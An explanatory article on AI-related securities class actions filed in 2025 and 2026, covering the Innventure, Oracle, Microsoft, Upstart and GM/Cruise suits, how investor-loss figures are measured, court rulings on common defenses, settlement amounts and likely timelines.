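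On May 28 the short seller Morpheus Research said it had found no evidence that the project existed. Innventure's shares fell 8.4% to $5.87. On August 13, after the market closed, Innventure reported that the site named in DarkNX's purchase order was no longer available and that Accelsius had removed the project from its internal bookings. The shares fell 55% to $1.62 the next day.

The August report partly confirms Morpheus's doubts, but the loss of a site does not show that the project was invented, and the purchase order suggests there was some kind of deal. The report also came with a quarterly net loss of $34.9 million and the suspension of Accelsius's revenue and cash-flow targets for the year. Some of those targets may have depended on DarkNX. If problems unrelated to DarkNX caused part of the fall in the shares, investors may not be able to recover that part of their loss.

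As with Oracle, much of the decline happened between the disclosures. Innventure's shares fell 39%, from $5.87 on May 28 to $3.60 at the close on August 13, with no further disclosure in the complaint. Traders may have gradually come to believe Morpheus, which would help explain the fall but would not be easy to prove.

The investors sued on August 28 in federal court in New York, and their class period runs from the DarkNX announcement to August 13. Innventure says it will defend itself vigorously. The deadline to apply for lead plaintiff was October 27, so the parties have probably not started arguing over dismissal.

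Power Solutions International, which makes engines and power systems, faces a suit over its growth and margins in power equipment for data centers. Margins are harder to sue over than a lost customer, because a manufacturer that expands quickly to meet demand often pays for new workers and production lines before they are efficient, so its sales can rise while its margins shrink. Investors would need to show that executives promised better margins when they already had figures for those costs, or that executives described a lasting problem as temporary.

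### The Trade Desk and a slow rollout

The case against The Trade Desk, which sells software that advertisers use to buy ads online, falls between the suits over forecasts and those over missing technology. The company was moving customers from an older platform to Kokai, an AI-based one it had built. Investors sued in February 2025, alleging that the company had presented the rollout as a success while struggling to carry it out.

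The truth allegedly emerged on February 12, 2025, when the company reported revenue below its own forecast and its chief executive acknowledged that Kokai had rolled out more slowly than expected. The shares fell by about a third the next day. The class period starts in May 2024 and covers roughly the nine months before the announcement. CRA includes the case in its sample of AI-related suits.

Claims about a product rollout can be checked against company records in a way that forecasts cannot. The Trade Desk must have known how many customers had switched to Kokai each month and how much they spent on it. If executives said in November that adoption was on schedule when an internal report showed it was well behind, the investors could prove that statement false without arguing about the quality of the AI. But slow adoption may not have caused the revenue miss, and a company can have good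 reasons to move important customers gradually.

### Missed expectations or known problems

Sasha Aganin of Cornerstone Research told CFO Dive that if investors are counting on fast growth and the business then runs into "a bump on the road", the share price may drop sharply and a class action may follow. By his explanation, AI-related suits have risen because AI is where investors' expectations are highest, and lawyers would have filed similar suits over online retailers or solar panels when those were in fashion.

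That explanation probably accounts for many of the filings, but it predicts which companies will be sued, not whether their executives told the truth. Executives at a fashionable company that missed its forecasts could also have lied. The better test is whether investors have identified a specific fact that executives could have known before they spoke.

| Suit | Fact that may have existed at the time | What has come out since |
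|---|---|---|
| Oracle, 2025 notes | A plan to borrow more | $38 billion of loans seven weeks later |
| Oracle, 2026 notes | OpenAI's missed targets | The pension fund's allegations |
| Oracle, shares | A funding gap, or spending far above forecast | The forecast doubled in six months |
| Fermi | A wavering customer | The customer ended a funding agreement |
| Innventure | Trouble with the DarkNX site | The site was no longer available by August 2026 |
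| The Trade Desk | A delayed rollout | The chief executive acknowledged it was slow |
| Nvidia | Huang's relationship with a customer's executive | Huang acknowledged an affair |

The ordinary explanation does not fit Nvidia's case, which did not begin with disappointing sales. Huang certainly knew about his own relationship. The dispute is over whether investors needed to hear about it and whether its disclosure caused their losses.

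The Oracle shareholders' original complaint best fits the ordinary explanation, because much of it consists of optimistic forecasts followed by bad news, and executives had openly said that spending would rise. The amended complaint will be stronger if the shareholders can show that Oracle lacked the money for its plans when it said otherwise. The claim over the 2025 notes is already stronger, because the bondholders have less to prove and the later loans make it more likely that Oracle had already planned to borrow more.

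For most of the other companies, the public evidence shows that a problem existed by the time they announced it, but not how much earlier it began. Plaintiffs' lawyers choose cases after a share price has collapsed, when warning signs are easy to see in hindsight. Innventure's investors need to find out when Accelsius first learned that the DarkNX site was in trouble. If it learned in July, the March 30 statement to investors that the agreement was proceeding as expected may have been honest, but if it learned in February, that statement would be very hard to explain.

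## What the investor-loss figures measure

In the first half of 2026, AI-related suits made up 13% of core filings (securities class actions other than merger suits). Cornerstone Research attributes 73% of the half-year's market losses to them. These losses come to $385 billion on one of the firm's two measures and $1,349 billion on the other. Both measure the drop in the sued companies' market value, and that drop can be many times what investors could recover in court.

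### How the two measures work

Disclosure Dollar Loss (DDL) covers the last few days of the class period, and Maximum Dollar Loss (MDL) goes back to the peak:

- DDL = market value on the trading day before the class period ends − market value on the trading day after it ends
- MDL = highest market value during the class period − market value on the trading day after it ends

Suppose Pellworth, the invented freight-software company, has 100 million shares. The short seller's report comes out in January 2026, on the last day of the class period.

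| Day | Share price | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, in September 2025 | $40 | $4 billion |
| Day before the report | $30 | $3 billion |
| Day after the report | $20 | $2 billion |

Pellworth's DDL is $3 billion minus $2 billion, or $1 billion. Its MDL is $4 billion minus $2 billion, or $2 billion. The extra $1 billion is market value the company lost between September and January, before anyone had published anything about the contract workers who typed in the invoices.

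Both measures depend on where the plaintiffs' lawyers end the class period. If they ended Pellworth's in March 2026, after a second piece of bad news, DDL would leave out January's $1 billion fall and include only the one in March.

### What Pellworth's investors could recover

Pellworth's investors would recover far less than $1 billion even if they won at trial. A simple estimate of their damages is:

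- Damages = price inflation per share × shares bought during the class period and still held when the truth came out

Price inflation is the amount that the false claim added to the share price. Economists usually infer it from how far the price falls when the truth comes out, excluding any part of the fall that had other causes.

Pellworth's shares fell $10, from $30 to $20. Software shares as a group fell 4% at the same time, and Pellworth's normally move 1.25 times as much as the group, so an economist would have expected a 5% fall, or $1.50, without any news about the company. Pellworth also announced that morning that it had lost a large customer to a cheaper rival, which the economist thinks accounts for another $2.50 of the fall. That leaves $6 for the news about the typists.

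Calculating the $1.50 is fairly routine. The $2.50 is much easier to dispute, because both pieces of company news reached the market on the same morning. Pellworth's expert might say that the lost customer explains $6 of the fall and the typists only $2.50.

The founders and other investors who bought before March 2025 own 70 million of the 100 million shares. Their holdings lost $700 million, but they didn't pay an inflated price, so they have no claim. The other 30 million shares belong to people who bought during the class period and still held them when the report came out. The estimate is therefore $6 × 30 million, or $180 million, which is 18% of Pellworth's DDL and 9% of its MDL.

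The $180 million also excludes the loss of an investor who bought at $40 in September and sold at $32 in December. She lost $8 a share, but if the false claim was still adding $6 to the price when she sold, she got back the $6 she had overpaid. In that case her loss had some other cause, and under *Dura* she can't recover it.

This estimate assumes that the false claim added $6 to the share price throughout the class period. If it added only $2 at first, and investors bought half of the 30 million shares during that time, damages would drop to $120 million. The Fourth Circuit's objection in the Boeing case concerned this step of estimating the inflation in the price on any given day.

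The number of shares is uncertain too. Trading records show how many shares changed hands, but not how often the same share did, so experts have to estimate how many buyers were still holding at the end. The 1995 Act also limits damages if the price recovers. If Pellworth's shares averaged $26 over the 90 days after the report, someone who paid $30 could recover at most $4 a share.

Damages can also be larger than DDL. If a newspaper had revealed part of the truth in November and the shares had dropped $5, the investors could claim for that fall as well, but DDL would not include it. Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends* (2026) gives a median of $660 million for "plaintiff-style damages", a proxy for investors' potential losses, in suits that settled in the first half of 2026. The median DDL for new suits was $581 million, but the two figures cover different suits.

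Cornerstone Research warns in its glossary against treating either index as an indicator of liability or a measure of potential damages.

Both measures include the effect of all information that reached the market, even information unrelated to the suit. They also include falls across an industry or the whole market, like the $1.50 in Pellworth's case.

### Two suits account for most of the total

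| Measure | AI-related suits | All suits | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDL | $385 billion | $529 billion | 73% |
| MDL | $1,349 billion | $1,858 billion | 73% |

Two AI-related suits account for $1,235 billion of the MDL. The other 13 AI-related suits total $114 billion, about 18% of the $623 billion left in the index without the first two.

Even that 18% depends on a few large cases. Cornerstone Research calls a suit with an MDL of at least $10 billion a "mega filing." There were 17, five of them AI-related. Leaving out all 17 better shows how ordinary AI-related suits compare with other suits.

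| Suits included | AI-related share of suits | AI-related share of MDL |
|---|---|---|
| All 117 | 13% | 73% |
| Without the two largest AI-related suits | 11% | 18% |
| Without any mega filings | 10% | About 5% |

The last figure is approximate because Cornerstone Research rounds its percentages, and the true share could be from 1% to 10%. The ten smaller AI-related suits have an average MDL of roughly $1 billion, about half the median for all suits.

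DDL is just as concentrated. Three AI-related suits account for about $374 billion of the $385 billion, and the other 12 average about $1 billion each.

Cornerstone Research doesn't name the two largest suits, but they are almost certainly the ones against Microsoft and Oracle. A press release from the data firm Securities Analytics Research, *Rule 10b-5 Securities Class Action Exposure Second Highest in 8 Years* (2026), identifies those two as the half-year's "mega cases" and puts the alleged losses at $357.4 billion for Microsoft and $142.4 billion for Oracle.

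Cornerstone Research's totals for each federal circuit, a group of states that share an appeals court, support this. No single circuit's MDL reaches the two suits' combined $1,235 billion, so they must be in different circuits. The Ninth Circuit has $1,026 billion and the Third has $485 billion. The only other pair that could reach the combined figure is the Ninth and the Second, but that would leave just $9 billion for the other 78 suits in those two circuits. One suit must therefore be in the Ninth Circuit, with an MDL of at least $750 billion, and the other is very probably in the Third.

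Microsoft's investors sued in Washington state, in the Ninth Circuit (City of St. Clair Shores Police and Fire Retirement System, *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws*, 2026). Oracle's shareholders sued in Delaware, in the Third Circuit (docket in Law360, *Barrows v. Oracle Corporation et al*, 2026).

A pension fund filed the Microsoft suit on June 12, less than three weeks before the half-year ended. If the suit's DDL is close to Securities Analytics Research's figure, a July filing would have reduced AI-related suits' share of the half-year's DDL Index from 73% to about 16%.

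### Three measures of the Oracle suit

The estimates for Oracle vary widely because each covers a different part of the fall in its shares.

| Measure | Oracle's figure | Part of the fall it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DDL | At most $28 billion | The end of the class period |
| Securities Analytics Research | $142.4 billion | Falls that investors attribute to the alleged fraud |
| MDL | Probably $209–485 billion | Everything since the peak |

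The limits for DDL and MDL come from Cornerstone Research's circuit totals, assuming that Oracle's is the large suit in the Third Circuit.

Oracle's class period ends on December 16, 2025. The next day the shares fell $10.19, from $188.65 to $178.46, according to BFA Law, a firm that represents investors. But Fortune (2025) reported that by December 10 the shares had already fallen about a third from a record high on September 10. From that high to December 17 they lost roughly $155, about 15 times the December 17 fall.

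Securities Analytics Research bases its figures on event studies, which normally exclude market-wide movements and count only price changes on the days when investors say the truth emerged. Its estimate is therefore closer to damages than MDL is, but it still includes losses on all of the company's shares, even those whose owners bought them years earlier and have no claim.

Its total for all suits rose by $414.3 billion from the second half of 2025, to $721.9 billion. The Microsoft and Oracle suits together account for $499.8 billion, more than the whole increase. Without them, the total would have been $222.1 billion, below the previous half-year's $307.6 billion. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since the earlier period probably included large suits too, but it shows that the increase is a poor measure of losses in the other cases.

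### The typical suit

One or two giant cases affect a median much less than an average. The median disclosure dollar loss (DDL) in the first half of 2026 was $581 million, while the average was $5.2 billion. Cornerstone Research calls that median the highest on record, which is true only in comparison with full years, because the median for the second half of 2025 was $613 million.

The median DDL fell slightly between those two half-years, while total DDL rose 77%. The difference was larger for MDL, where the median fell 23% and the total rose 86%.

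The total MDL for the first half of 2026 wasn't a record either. It was slightly lower than the $1,902 billion total for the first half of 2025. CFO Dive (2026) reported that it had risen from $1 trillion in the first half of 2025, but $1 trillion was the total for the second half of that year. The highest half-year total was $2,472 billion, in the first half of 2023, a year in which Cornerstone Research counted only seven AI-related suits. DDL for the first half of 2026 was the second highest, after the first half of 2022.

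Share prices have also fallen further in percentage terms. The median fall at the end of the class period was 23%, the largest in 14 years. This figure is useful because Cornerstone Research adjusts its dollar figures for consumer prices but not for stock market growth, so the same percentage fall tends to produce a larger dollar loss as companies become more valuable.

A large percentage fall doesn't necessarily mean a large dollar loss. In the pump-and-dump suits, the median fall was 85%, but the median DDL was only $386 million because the companies were small.

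### Why these are not losses from AI washing

Descriptions of these figures are often less precise than their definitions. Cornerstone Research calls them "alleged investor losses" in its press release, and InvestmentNews' *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (2026) repeats the phrase. Readers who equate AI suits with AI-washing suits could easily conclude that exaggerated claims about AI cost investors more than $1 trillion.

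The two largest suits are mainly about spending and growth. The suit against Oracle is about the cost of its data centers and when the spending would pay off, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Investor Sues Over Mounting Spending on AI Data Centers* (2026). That isn't AI washing in CRA's (2026) narrow sense. If neither of the two suits qualifies, AI washing accounts for at most $114 billion of the MDL, or 6% of the index, which is the total for the other 13 suits.

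The Microsoft suit is harder to classify, because investors also accuse the company of misrepresenting revenue growth from Copilot, its AI assistant. Shah and colleagues count false claims about AI revenue as AI washing, so they might include this suit. Including it would add at least $750 billion, or 40% of the index, to the AI-washing total.

Even so, a loss of that size can't be attributed to AI washing. The Daily Record (2026) reports that the news behind the suit included slower growth at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and quarterly capital spending of $37.5 billion, above the $34.3 billion analysts had expected. Investors could have sold because of either, regardless of what Microsoft had said about Copilot. No court has found that those statements were false.

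The Richtech suit is a much clearer example of alleged AI washing, but its DDL is about $330 million, based on roughly 218 million shares. That is less than 0.1% of the AI-related total. Even this figure exaggerates the harm to most shareholders, because much of the lost value had existed for only two days. Richtech's market value fell by about $50 million between the Monday before the Microsoft announcement and the Friday after Hunterbrook's article.

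## How courts have ruled and what cases have settled for

Investors who settle usually recover a small part of what they say they lost. In Section 10(b) suits that settled in the first half of 2026, the median payment was 5.4% of "plaintiff-style damages", according to Cooley. At that rate, Pellworth's investors would get about $10 million, or 1% of the company's disclosure dollar loss (DDL), for their $180 million claim.

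Most AI-related suits haven't been resolved yet. In *More buzz than sting*, an article for the insurance broker WTW, Orr and Wright (2025) examined the 53 AI-related suits on Stanford's list through June 2025. Courts had dismissed ten, the parties had settled seven, and 36 were unresolved.

### Five common defenses

A company that asks a judge to dismiss a suit usually raises several defenses for each challenged statement, and any one of them can remove the statement from the case.

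| Defense | Statement | Company | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puffery | AI with "magical" abilities | Upstart | Yes |
| Puffery | A model that can approve more loans at lower rates | Upstart | No |
| Safe harbor for forecasts | An expected agreement with a major customer | Vicor | Yes |
| No falsity | Robotaxis "safer than a human driver" | General Motors (GM) | Yes |
| No falsity | "Complex AI software" | GigaCloud | No |
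| No scienter | Cars that can drive without intervention | Tesla | Yes |
| No scienter | Robotaxis with "Level 4" autonomy | Cruise, GM's robotaxi company | Only for some executives |
| No loss causation | An incomplete account of a crash | Cruise | No |

In September 2023, a federal judge in Ohio ruled that Upstart's statements about "magical" AI that would "shine" in risky periods were puffery, meaning they were too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, according to Mealey's *Judge: Statements That AI Lending Platform Is "Magical" Were Optimistic Puffery* (2023). But he let investors sue over the statement that Upstart's model could approve more loans at lower rates than traditional systems. Investors can test that statement, unlike the word "magical," by comparing Upstart's loans with a traditional lender's.

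Companies can also argue that an executive was only giving an opinion. In August 2025 a California judge dismissed a suit against GitLab, which sells software development tools, over the abilities of its AI platform. Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, say it helped that GitLab's executives kept using phrases such as "we believe" and "we feel". The three, all lawyers at Cooley, recommend such phrases to companies as a defense. The phrases don't protect an executive who says "we believe our AI is the most accurate" after seeing tests that convinced her it isn't.

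The safe harbor in the 1995 Act protects a forecast if the company identifies it as one and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It also protects a forecast if investors can't show that the speaker actually knew it was false, so proving recklessness isn't enough. In June 2025 a California judge applied similar reasoning to dismiss claims against Vicor over an agreement with an existing customer for an AI-related service. The company had described the agreement as something it expected, not as a concrete deal.

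The safe harbor doesn't cover statements about the present or statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Fermi therefore can't rely on it to defend what it told investors at the time of its October 2025 offering, which they are suing over.

To show that a statement was false, investors need facts that contradict it. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said that Cruise's cars were already safer than human drivers. Investors cited examples of erratic driving and a calculation that, if all cars crashed as often as Cruise's, they would hit children more than 27 times a day. The judge dismissed the claim over her statement because the complaint didn't say how often human drivers hit children, according to the opinion in FindLaw's *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation*.

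Specific accounts from former employees can supply the facts a complaint needs. GigaCloud, which runs an online marketplace, said it used "complex AI software". Its investors, citing IT and supply chain employees, alleged that the company relied on manual computations and needed 100 IT staff to maintain them. In January 2025 a New York judge found these allegations enough to plead that the statement was false, according to Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025), an article by lawyers at Alston & Bird. GitLab's investors also relied on former employees, but none of the three named a feature that had underperformed.

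Tesla's investors had trouble showing falsity and scienter. They sued over statements about self-driving technology from 2019 to 2023, including claims that Tesla's cars could complete trips without human intervention. A former employee said that the company's Autopilot department "absolutely" knew the claims were exaggerated. In September 2024 a California judge found the employee's account too vague. She also found that the investors hadn't described any document showing Elon Musk that the software couldn't do what he said. According to Insurance Journal, she was not persuaded by Musk's profit of nearly $34 billion from selling Tesla shares during the class period.

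The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit against Tesla in December 2025. Tesla had warned that its technology was "highly complex", and the judges thought this weakened any inference that Musk had missed his deadlines through fraud. But the warning could support either side. An honest engineer may underestimate a hard problem, while an executive who knows that a problem is unusually hard has less reason to promise a date. Under *Tellabs*, investors prevail on this question if the inferences of fraud and honest error are equally strong.

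Companies have a harder time winning on loss causation at this stage. After a Cruise car hit a pedestrian in October 2023, Cruise didn't tell reporters in its account of the crash that the car had then dragged her. Four days after the crash, Forbes reported a local politician's allegation about the dragging. Cruise argued that investors therefore learned nothing new when it admitted the dragging on October 24. The judge disagreed because Cruise had not confirmed the allegation when Forbes asked. Richtech has a better version of this argument because Richtech itself had earlier disclosed its "non-commercial" work with Microsoft.

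### What survived in the General Motors case

In February 2021, Cruise was worth about $30 billion, and GM later suggested that the business could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade. Later, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, Cruise recalled its entire fleet, and GM's investors sued.

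In March 2025 Judge Shalina Kumar dismissed many of their claims but not all of them.

| Statement | Ruling in March 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Fully driverless" | Dismissed | Investors knew it meant no safety driver in the car |
| "The human out of the loop" | Dismissed | No strong inference that the speaker knew it was false |
| "Safer than a human driver" | Dismissed | No comparison with human drivers |
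| "Level 4", by GM executives | Dismissed | No strong inference of scienter |
| "Level 4", by Cruise's Kyle Vogt and Wayne West | Survived | They received reports about the problems |
| Cruise could earn revenue without more research | Survived | The defendants objected too late |
| The account of the crash | Survived against Vogt and Cruise | Vogt knew about the dragging |

Several of these statements were about how much human help the cars needed. According to the complaint, Cruise employed 1.5 workers per car, and the workers stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Judge Kumar held that this level of help was consistent with the phrase "fully driverless", because GM had repeatedly explained that the phrase meant no driver in the vehicle, and Cruise had disclosed its remote operators.

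Daniel Ammann, who ran Cruise until December 2021, went further and said that the cars operated with "the human out of the loop". Judge Kumar agreed that investors could take this to mean no human input at all, and the defendants did not dispute that humans were involved. She still dismissed the claims over this statement, because the investors had not shown that Ammann had seen the facts about remote operators. The Alston & Bird lawyers write in Law360 that she declined to dismiss these claims, but that is true only of her ruling on falsity, earlier in the same opinion.

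The surviving claim about human oversight concerns "Level 4", a term from a scale published by the Society of Automotive Engineers. A Level 4 system must do all the driving within the conditions it is designed for and, when something goes wrong, bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The investors alleged that remote operators directed the cars 2–4% of the time, and that cars often stalled in traffic or blocked emergency vehicles. If so, Cruise may have failed both requirements.

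Pao and colleagues read the ruling as a warning against technical language. They say that "fully driverless" and "Level 4" conveyed essentially the same thing, and that the claim over the technical term survived because judges lack the expertise to evaluate it early in a case. The opinion only partly supports this reading. Judge Kumar did leave some technical questions for later, but she also compared the allegations with the published definition in detail. The plain-English phrase "the human out of the loop" also met the test for falsity. The claim over "fully driverless" failed because GM had explained what it meant by the phrase. The ruling gives companies a reason to define their terms and investors a reason to look for statements that refer to a published standard.

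The judge decided most of the rest based on what information the executives had. Vogt, who succeeded Ammann, received monthly reports on how often remote operators intervened, and a former employee said Vogt got calls "almost every night" about malfunctioning cars. West, the chief operating officer, received similar reports. Barra chaired Cruise's board and got quarterly updates, but the judge wouldn't infer from this that Barra knew the cars were failing the Level 4 requirements. The judge contrasted Vogt and West with Musk, in whose case investors had not identified the documents he saw.

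Lawyers on both sides presented the March ruling as a success. The investors' law firm, Labaton Keller Sucharow, says on its page *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* that it "largely overcame" GM's motion. GM's law firm, Paul, Weiss, stresses how many statements the judge removed in *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026).

On February 11, 2026, Judge Kumar dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its executives, which concerned statements such as Vogt's remark that there was "basically zero incremental work to get to revenue". The investors had said in court that each defendant was liable only for its own statements, and GM's executives hadn't made these. Judge Kumar still thought the investors had adequately alleged that some of the statements were misleading, as Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors'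 Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reported.

The "full dismissal" in the law firm's headline therefore applies only to GM's side. Claims against Cruise and its former executives continue, and on May 29, 2026, the investors asked the judge to certify a class, according to Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*. A database that records one outcome per case could list this one as dismissed in part, dismissed or ongoing, depending on which defendants it tracks.

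### Upstart's two suits

Upstart uses AI to assess loan risk and earns most of its revenue from fees that banks pay. Investors have sued it over two versions of this technology, alleging nearly opposite faults.

In the 2022 Upstart suit, investors say the company's model could not adequately account for economic changes such as rising interest rates. They say that, as a result, fewer applicants got loans and Upstart was likely to have to fund some loans with its own money. The September 2023 ruling on "magical" AI let the investors pursue their claims about what the model could do, but not their claims against Third Point, an early investor that had sold all its Upstart shares.

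Upstart asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that the investors had not met an essential part of the test for scienter. He refused in August 2024 because no single factor in the test is decisive, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Rethink Partial Dismissal Of Stock Drop Suit* (2024). Federal courts in Ohio and Michigan can weigh nine factors, including suspicious share sales and differences between internal reports and public statements. Courts would dismiss almost every case if investors had to satisfy all nine, which include evidence of bribery by a top official.

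In March 2025 the judge in *Crain v. Upstart Holdings, Inc. et al* certified a class, making the case one of the AI-related suits that are furthest along. Law360 says the case concerns an alleged $2.7 billion scheme of insider share sales. Nobody has yet proved that Upstart misled anyone.

The newer suit, filed in California on April 7, 2026, concerns Model 22, which Upstart launched in May 2025. The company said the model would raise loan approval rates, and it increased its revenue forecast in May and again in August. On November 4 it missed its quarterly forecast and said that Model 22 had "overreacted" to signs of economic trouble and approved too few loans. The shares fell about 10%, according to The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026).

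Upstart's explanation helps the investors because the company itself blamed the model. It also said it had "knowingly" made the model more conservative about credit. If executives knew in August how much this was reducing approvals, they would have trouble explaining why they raised the forecast that month.

The timing is a problem for the investors because Upstart said its model overreacted during the third quarter, which began in July, while the class period starts on May 14. A statement in May about the model's accuracy may have been true at the time. The investors need evidence, such as approval data from May and June, that the model was already overreacting.

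The forecasts probably qualify for the safe harbor if Upstart attached adequate warnings. Claims about how well Model 22 was already working are more promising for the investors, because they resemble the claims that survived in Ohio. However, the Ohio ruling doesn't bind the California judge, and a cautious model isn't obviously defective, because a lender can lose much more by approving bad customers than it loses in fees by turning down good ones.

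### Are AI suits dismissed less often?

Lawyers at Alston & Bird reviewed nine early rulings in AI-related suits filed from January 2023 through June 2025. Judges had granted every motion to dismiss in whole or in part. The lawyers concluded that these suits were no more likely to survive than average.

Shikowitz and colleagues, who represent investors at Bleichmar Fonti & Auld, wrote in May 2026 that AI-related suits "tend to settle at higher rates and are dismissed less frequently" than other securities suits, but they gave no figures.

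These two claims can both be true, because a partial dismissal lets a case continue. A judge grants a motion in part whether the ruling removes one statement out of 20 or 19. The GM ruling, one of the nine, left investors with several claims. The lawyers' article doesn't say how many of the nine suits ended.

Nine rulings are also too few to draw much from. If judges normally denied one motion in five outright, a run of nine rulings with no outright denial would still happen by chance about 13% of the time.

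Orr and Wright's figures allow a rough test of the investors' lawyers' claim. Courts had dismissed ten of the 17 suits that had reached an outcome, or 59%. Cornerstone Research's figures imply a dismissal rate of about 49% for securities suits since 1997 that had ended, excluding merger suits. At that rate, courts would have dismissed about eight of the 17. The difference is no evidence that AI suits fare better than other securities suits, and only weak evidence that they fare worse.

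Even this comparison is somewhat unfair to investors. Dismissals take a median of 1.5 years and settlements 3.7, so among recent suits, many will have been dismissed before others have had time to settle. Shikowitz and colleagues also wrote six months after Orr and Wright and may have had newer outcomes, but without their figures, their claim is best treated as unsupported.

The 2026 rulings are mixed. A court ruled for GM in February, and a judge dismissed the Innodata suit in April, but Oracle's bondholders, who didn't have to plead scienter, defeated a motion to dismiss in December. Apple and Oddity Tech were still waiting for rulings in May. Either ruling would be a useful test because both suits concern what a company's AI could do.

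NERA counted 56 dismissals of securities class actions of all kinds in the first half of 2026, a pace of 112 a year, down from 136 in 2025. The drop could reflect slower rulings, fewer cases ready for a decision, or stronger complaints.

### Appeals over risk warnings and damages

Rulings by federal appeals courts can affect many AI suits at once, because trial judges in the same circuit must follow them.

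One dispute is whether a company misleads investors by warning that a problem "could" happen when it already has. The Ninth Circuit accepted such a claim in 2023, in a suit over Facebook's warnings about misuse of its users' data, and the Supreme Court left that ruling in place in 2024. An AI company in California could therefore face a similar claim if it warns that its model "may" assess the economy incorrectly when the model already does. Investors must still show that the problem existed when the company issued the warning.

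Other appeals concern class certification. Damages experts had often given only general descriptions of their methods at this stage and left the details for later, but the Fourth Circuit rejected that approach in the Boeing case.

Suppose contract workers typed in 20% of Pellworth's invoices in March 2025 and 60% by January 2026. The claim of "no human involvement" was false throughout, but the truth would have worried investors much less in March. The price drop after the short seller's report reflected the January facts. An expert might estimate the March inflation by assuming that inflation grew in line with the share of invoices people typed. Pellworth would argue that investors cared only whether typists existed at all, or only whether they made the business unprofitable. After Boeing, a judge in the Fourth Circuit can insist on hearing the expert's method before certifying the class.

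In August 2025, the Sixth Circuit threw out the certification of a class of investors in FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and required a rigorous analysis of the proposed damages model, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *In re First Energy Corp*. The Chamber, a business lobby, had supported FirstEnergy in the appeal.

The FirstEnergy ruling matters more for the AI cases that are furthest along, the GM suit and the 2022 Upstart suit, because both are in the Sixth Circuit. The Upstart judge certified the class more than four months before the ruling, so Upstart has grounds to ask him to reconsider the damages model. GM's investors applied for class certification after the ruling and had time to prepare for the stricter test.

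The same ruling limits another way of proving reliance. When a case is mainly about what a company left out, courts can presume that investors relied on the omission, without proof that the shares traded in an efficient market. The Sixth Circuit held that a suit over both false statements and omissions must clear a "high bar" to qualify for this presumption. Many plaintiffs in AI cases allege that a company both exaggerated its technology and hid its defects, so they will usually have to prove market efficiency.

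So far, few of the new suits are in these two circuits. Of the 15 AI-related suits Cornerstone Research counted in the first half of 2026, six are in the Ninth Circuit, three each in the Second and Third, one each in the First, Fifth and Sixth, and none in the Fourth. Judges elsewhere can follow the Boeing ruling if they find it persuasive, but they don't have to.

### What AI suits have settled for

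Shah and colleagues found eight AI-related suits with final settlements as of January 30, 2026. The settlements ranged from $1.3 million, paid by the consumer products company Aterian, to $189 million, paid by the self-driving truck company TuSimple.

The eight settlements had a mean of about $33 million but a median of only $4.1 million. They totaled about $264 million, and TuSimple accounted for 72% of that. The other seven totaled $74.8 million, with a mean of $10.7 million and a median of $4.1 million or slightly less. The $33 million mean is therefore probably far too high an estimate of what an ordinary AI suit would cost a company.

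| Settlements | Number | Median | Mean | Mean without TuSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related, Shah and colleagues | 8 | $4.1 million | $33.0 million | $10.7 million |
| AI-related, Orr and Wright | 7 | $11.5 million | $38.4 million | $13.3 million |
| All securities suits, 2020–2024 | – | About $12 million | $39.6 million | – |
| All securities suits, 2017–2025 | – | $13 million | $46.8 million | – |
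| All securities suits, first half of 2026 | 39 | $20 million | $56.4 million | – |

Shah and colleagues' median suggests that AI suits settle for about a third of the usual amount, while Orr and Wright's suggests that they settle for almost as much as other suits. The two lists must differ by more than one added case, because Orr and Wright's seven settlements total about $269 million, more than the total for Shah and colleagues' eight. Shah and colleagues removed seven suits from the Stanford list that Orr and Wright used, and some of those may have settled for larger sums. With so few settlements, adding or removing one or two can change the median by millions of dollars.

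Estimated damages are the most important predictor of what a Section 10(b) case settles for, according to Cooley's summary of Cornerstone Research's findings. Settlements also tend to be larger when the company has more assets, an institution leads the case, or the investors add Section 11 claims. A small settlement therefore doesn't necessarily mean the claims were weak. If the early AI defendants were mostly small companies, their settlements would be small even if the accusations were true. But a payment as low as $1.3 million is also weak evidence of wrongdoing, because settling may be cheaper than continuing to fight.

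Later settlements could change the averages quickly. A database might include Nvidia's proposed $290 million settlement over cryptocurrency demand only because Nvidia makes AI chips. Adding it to Shah and colleagues' eight settlements would raise their mean from $33 million to about $62 million. Apple's $250 million Siri settlement doesn't belong in a list of securities settlements because it is with iPhone buyers.

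The suits against Microsoft and Oracle could matter more than all of these. Both companies have large assets, and two fund managers lead the Oracle shareholders' case. But the 5.4% median doesn't apply to the alleged losses in such cases, because very large cases typically settle for a smaller percentage of damages than ordinary ones, and the published loss figures don't measure damages.

### When the 2026 suits may end

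Suits that settled in the first half of 2026 took a median of 3.7 years, up from 3.3 years in 2025, according to NERA. Adding NERA's medians to the filing dates gives a rough timetable for some of the suits filed in 2026.

| Suit | Filed | Typical dismissal date | Typical settlement date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richtech and Oracle's shareholders | Early February 2026 | August 2027 | October 2029 |
| Upstart, Model 22 | April 2026 | October 2027 | December 2029 |
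| Microsoft, AI spending | June 2026 | December 2027 | February 2030 |
| Nvidia and Megaspeed | November 2026 | May 2028 | July 2030 |

Some of the 2026 suits could take longer than the median time to settle and continue well into the 2030s. Only one of the seven settlements in Orr and Wright's sample came from a suit filed after 2022.

Dismissals usually come before settlements, so the early results for the 2026 suits will probably look bad for investors. Suppose judges eventually dismiss ten of 20 suits and the other ten settle. If each suit took the median time for its outcome, all ten dismissals would come before any settlement, and the dismissal rate among resolved suits after two years would be 100%.

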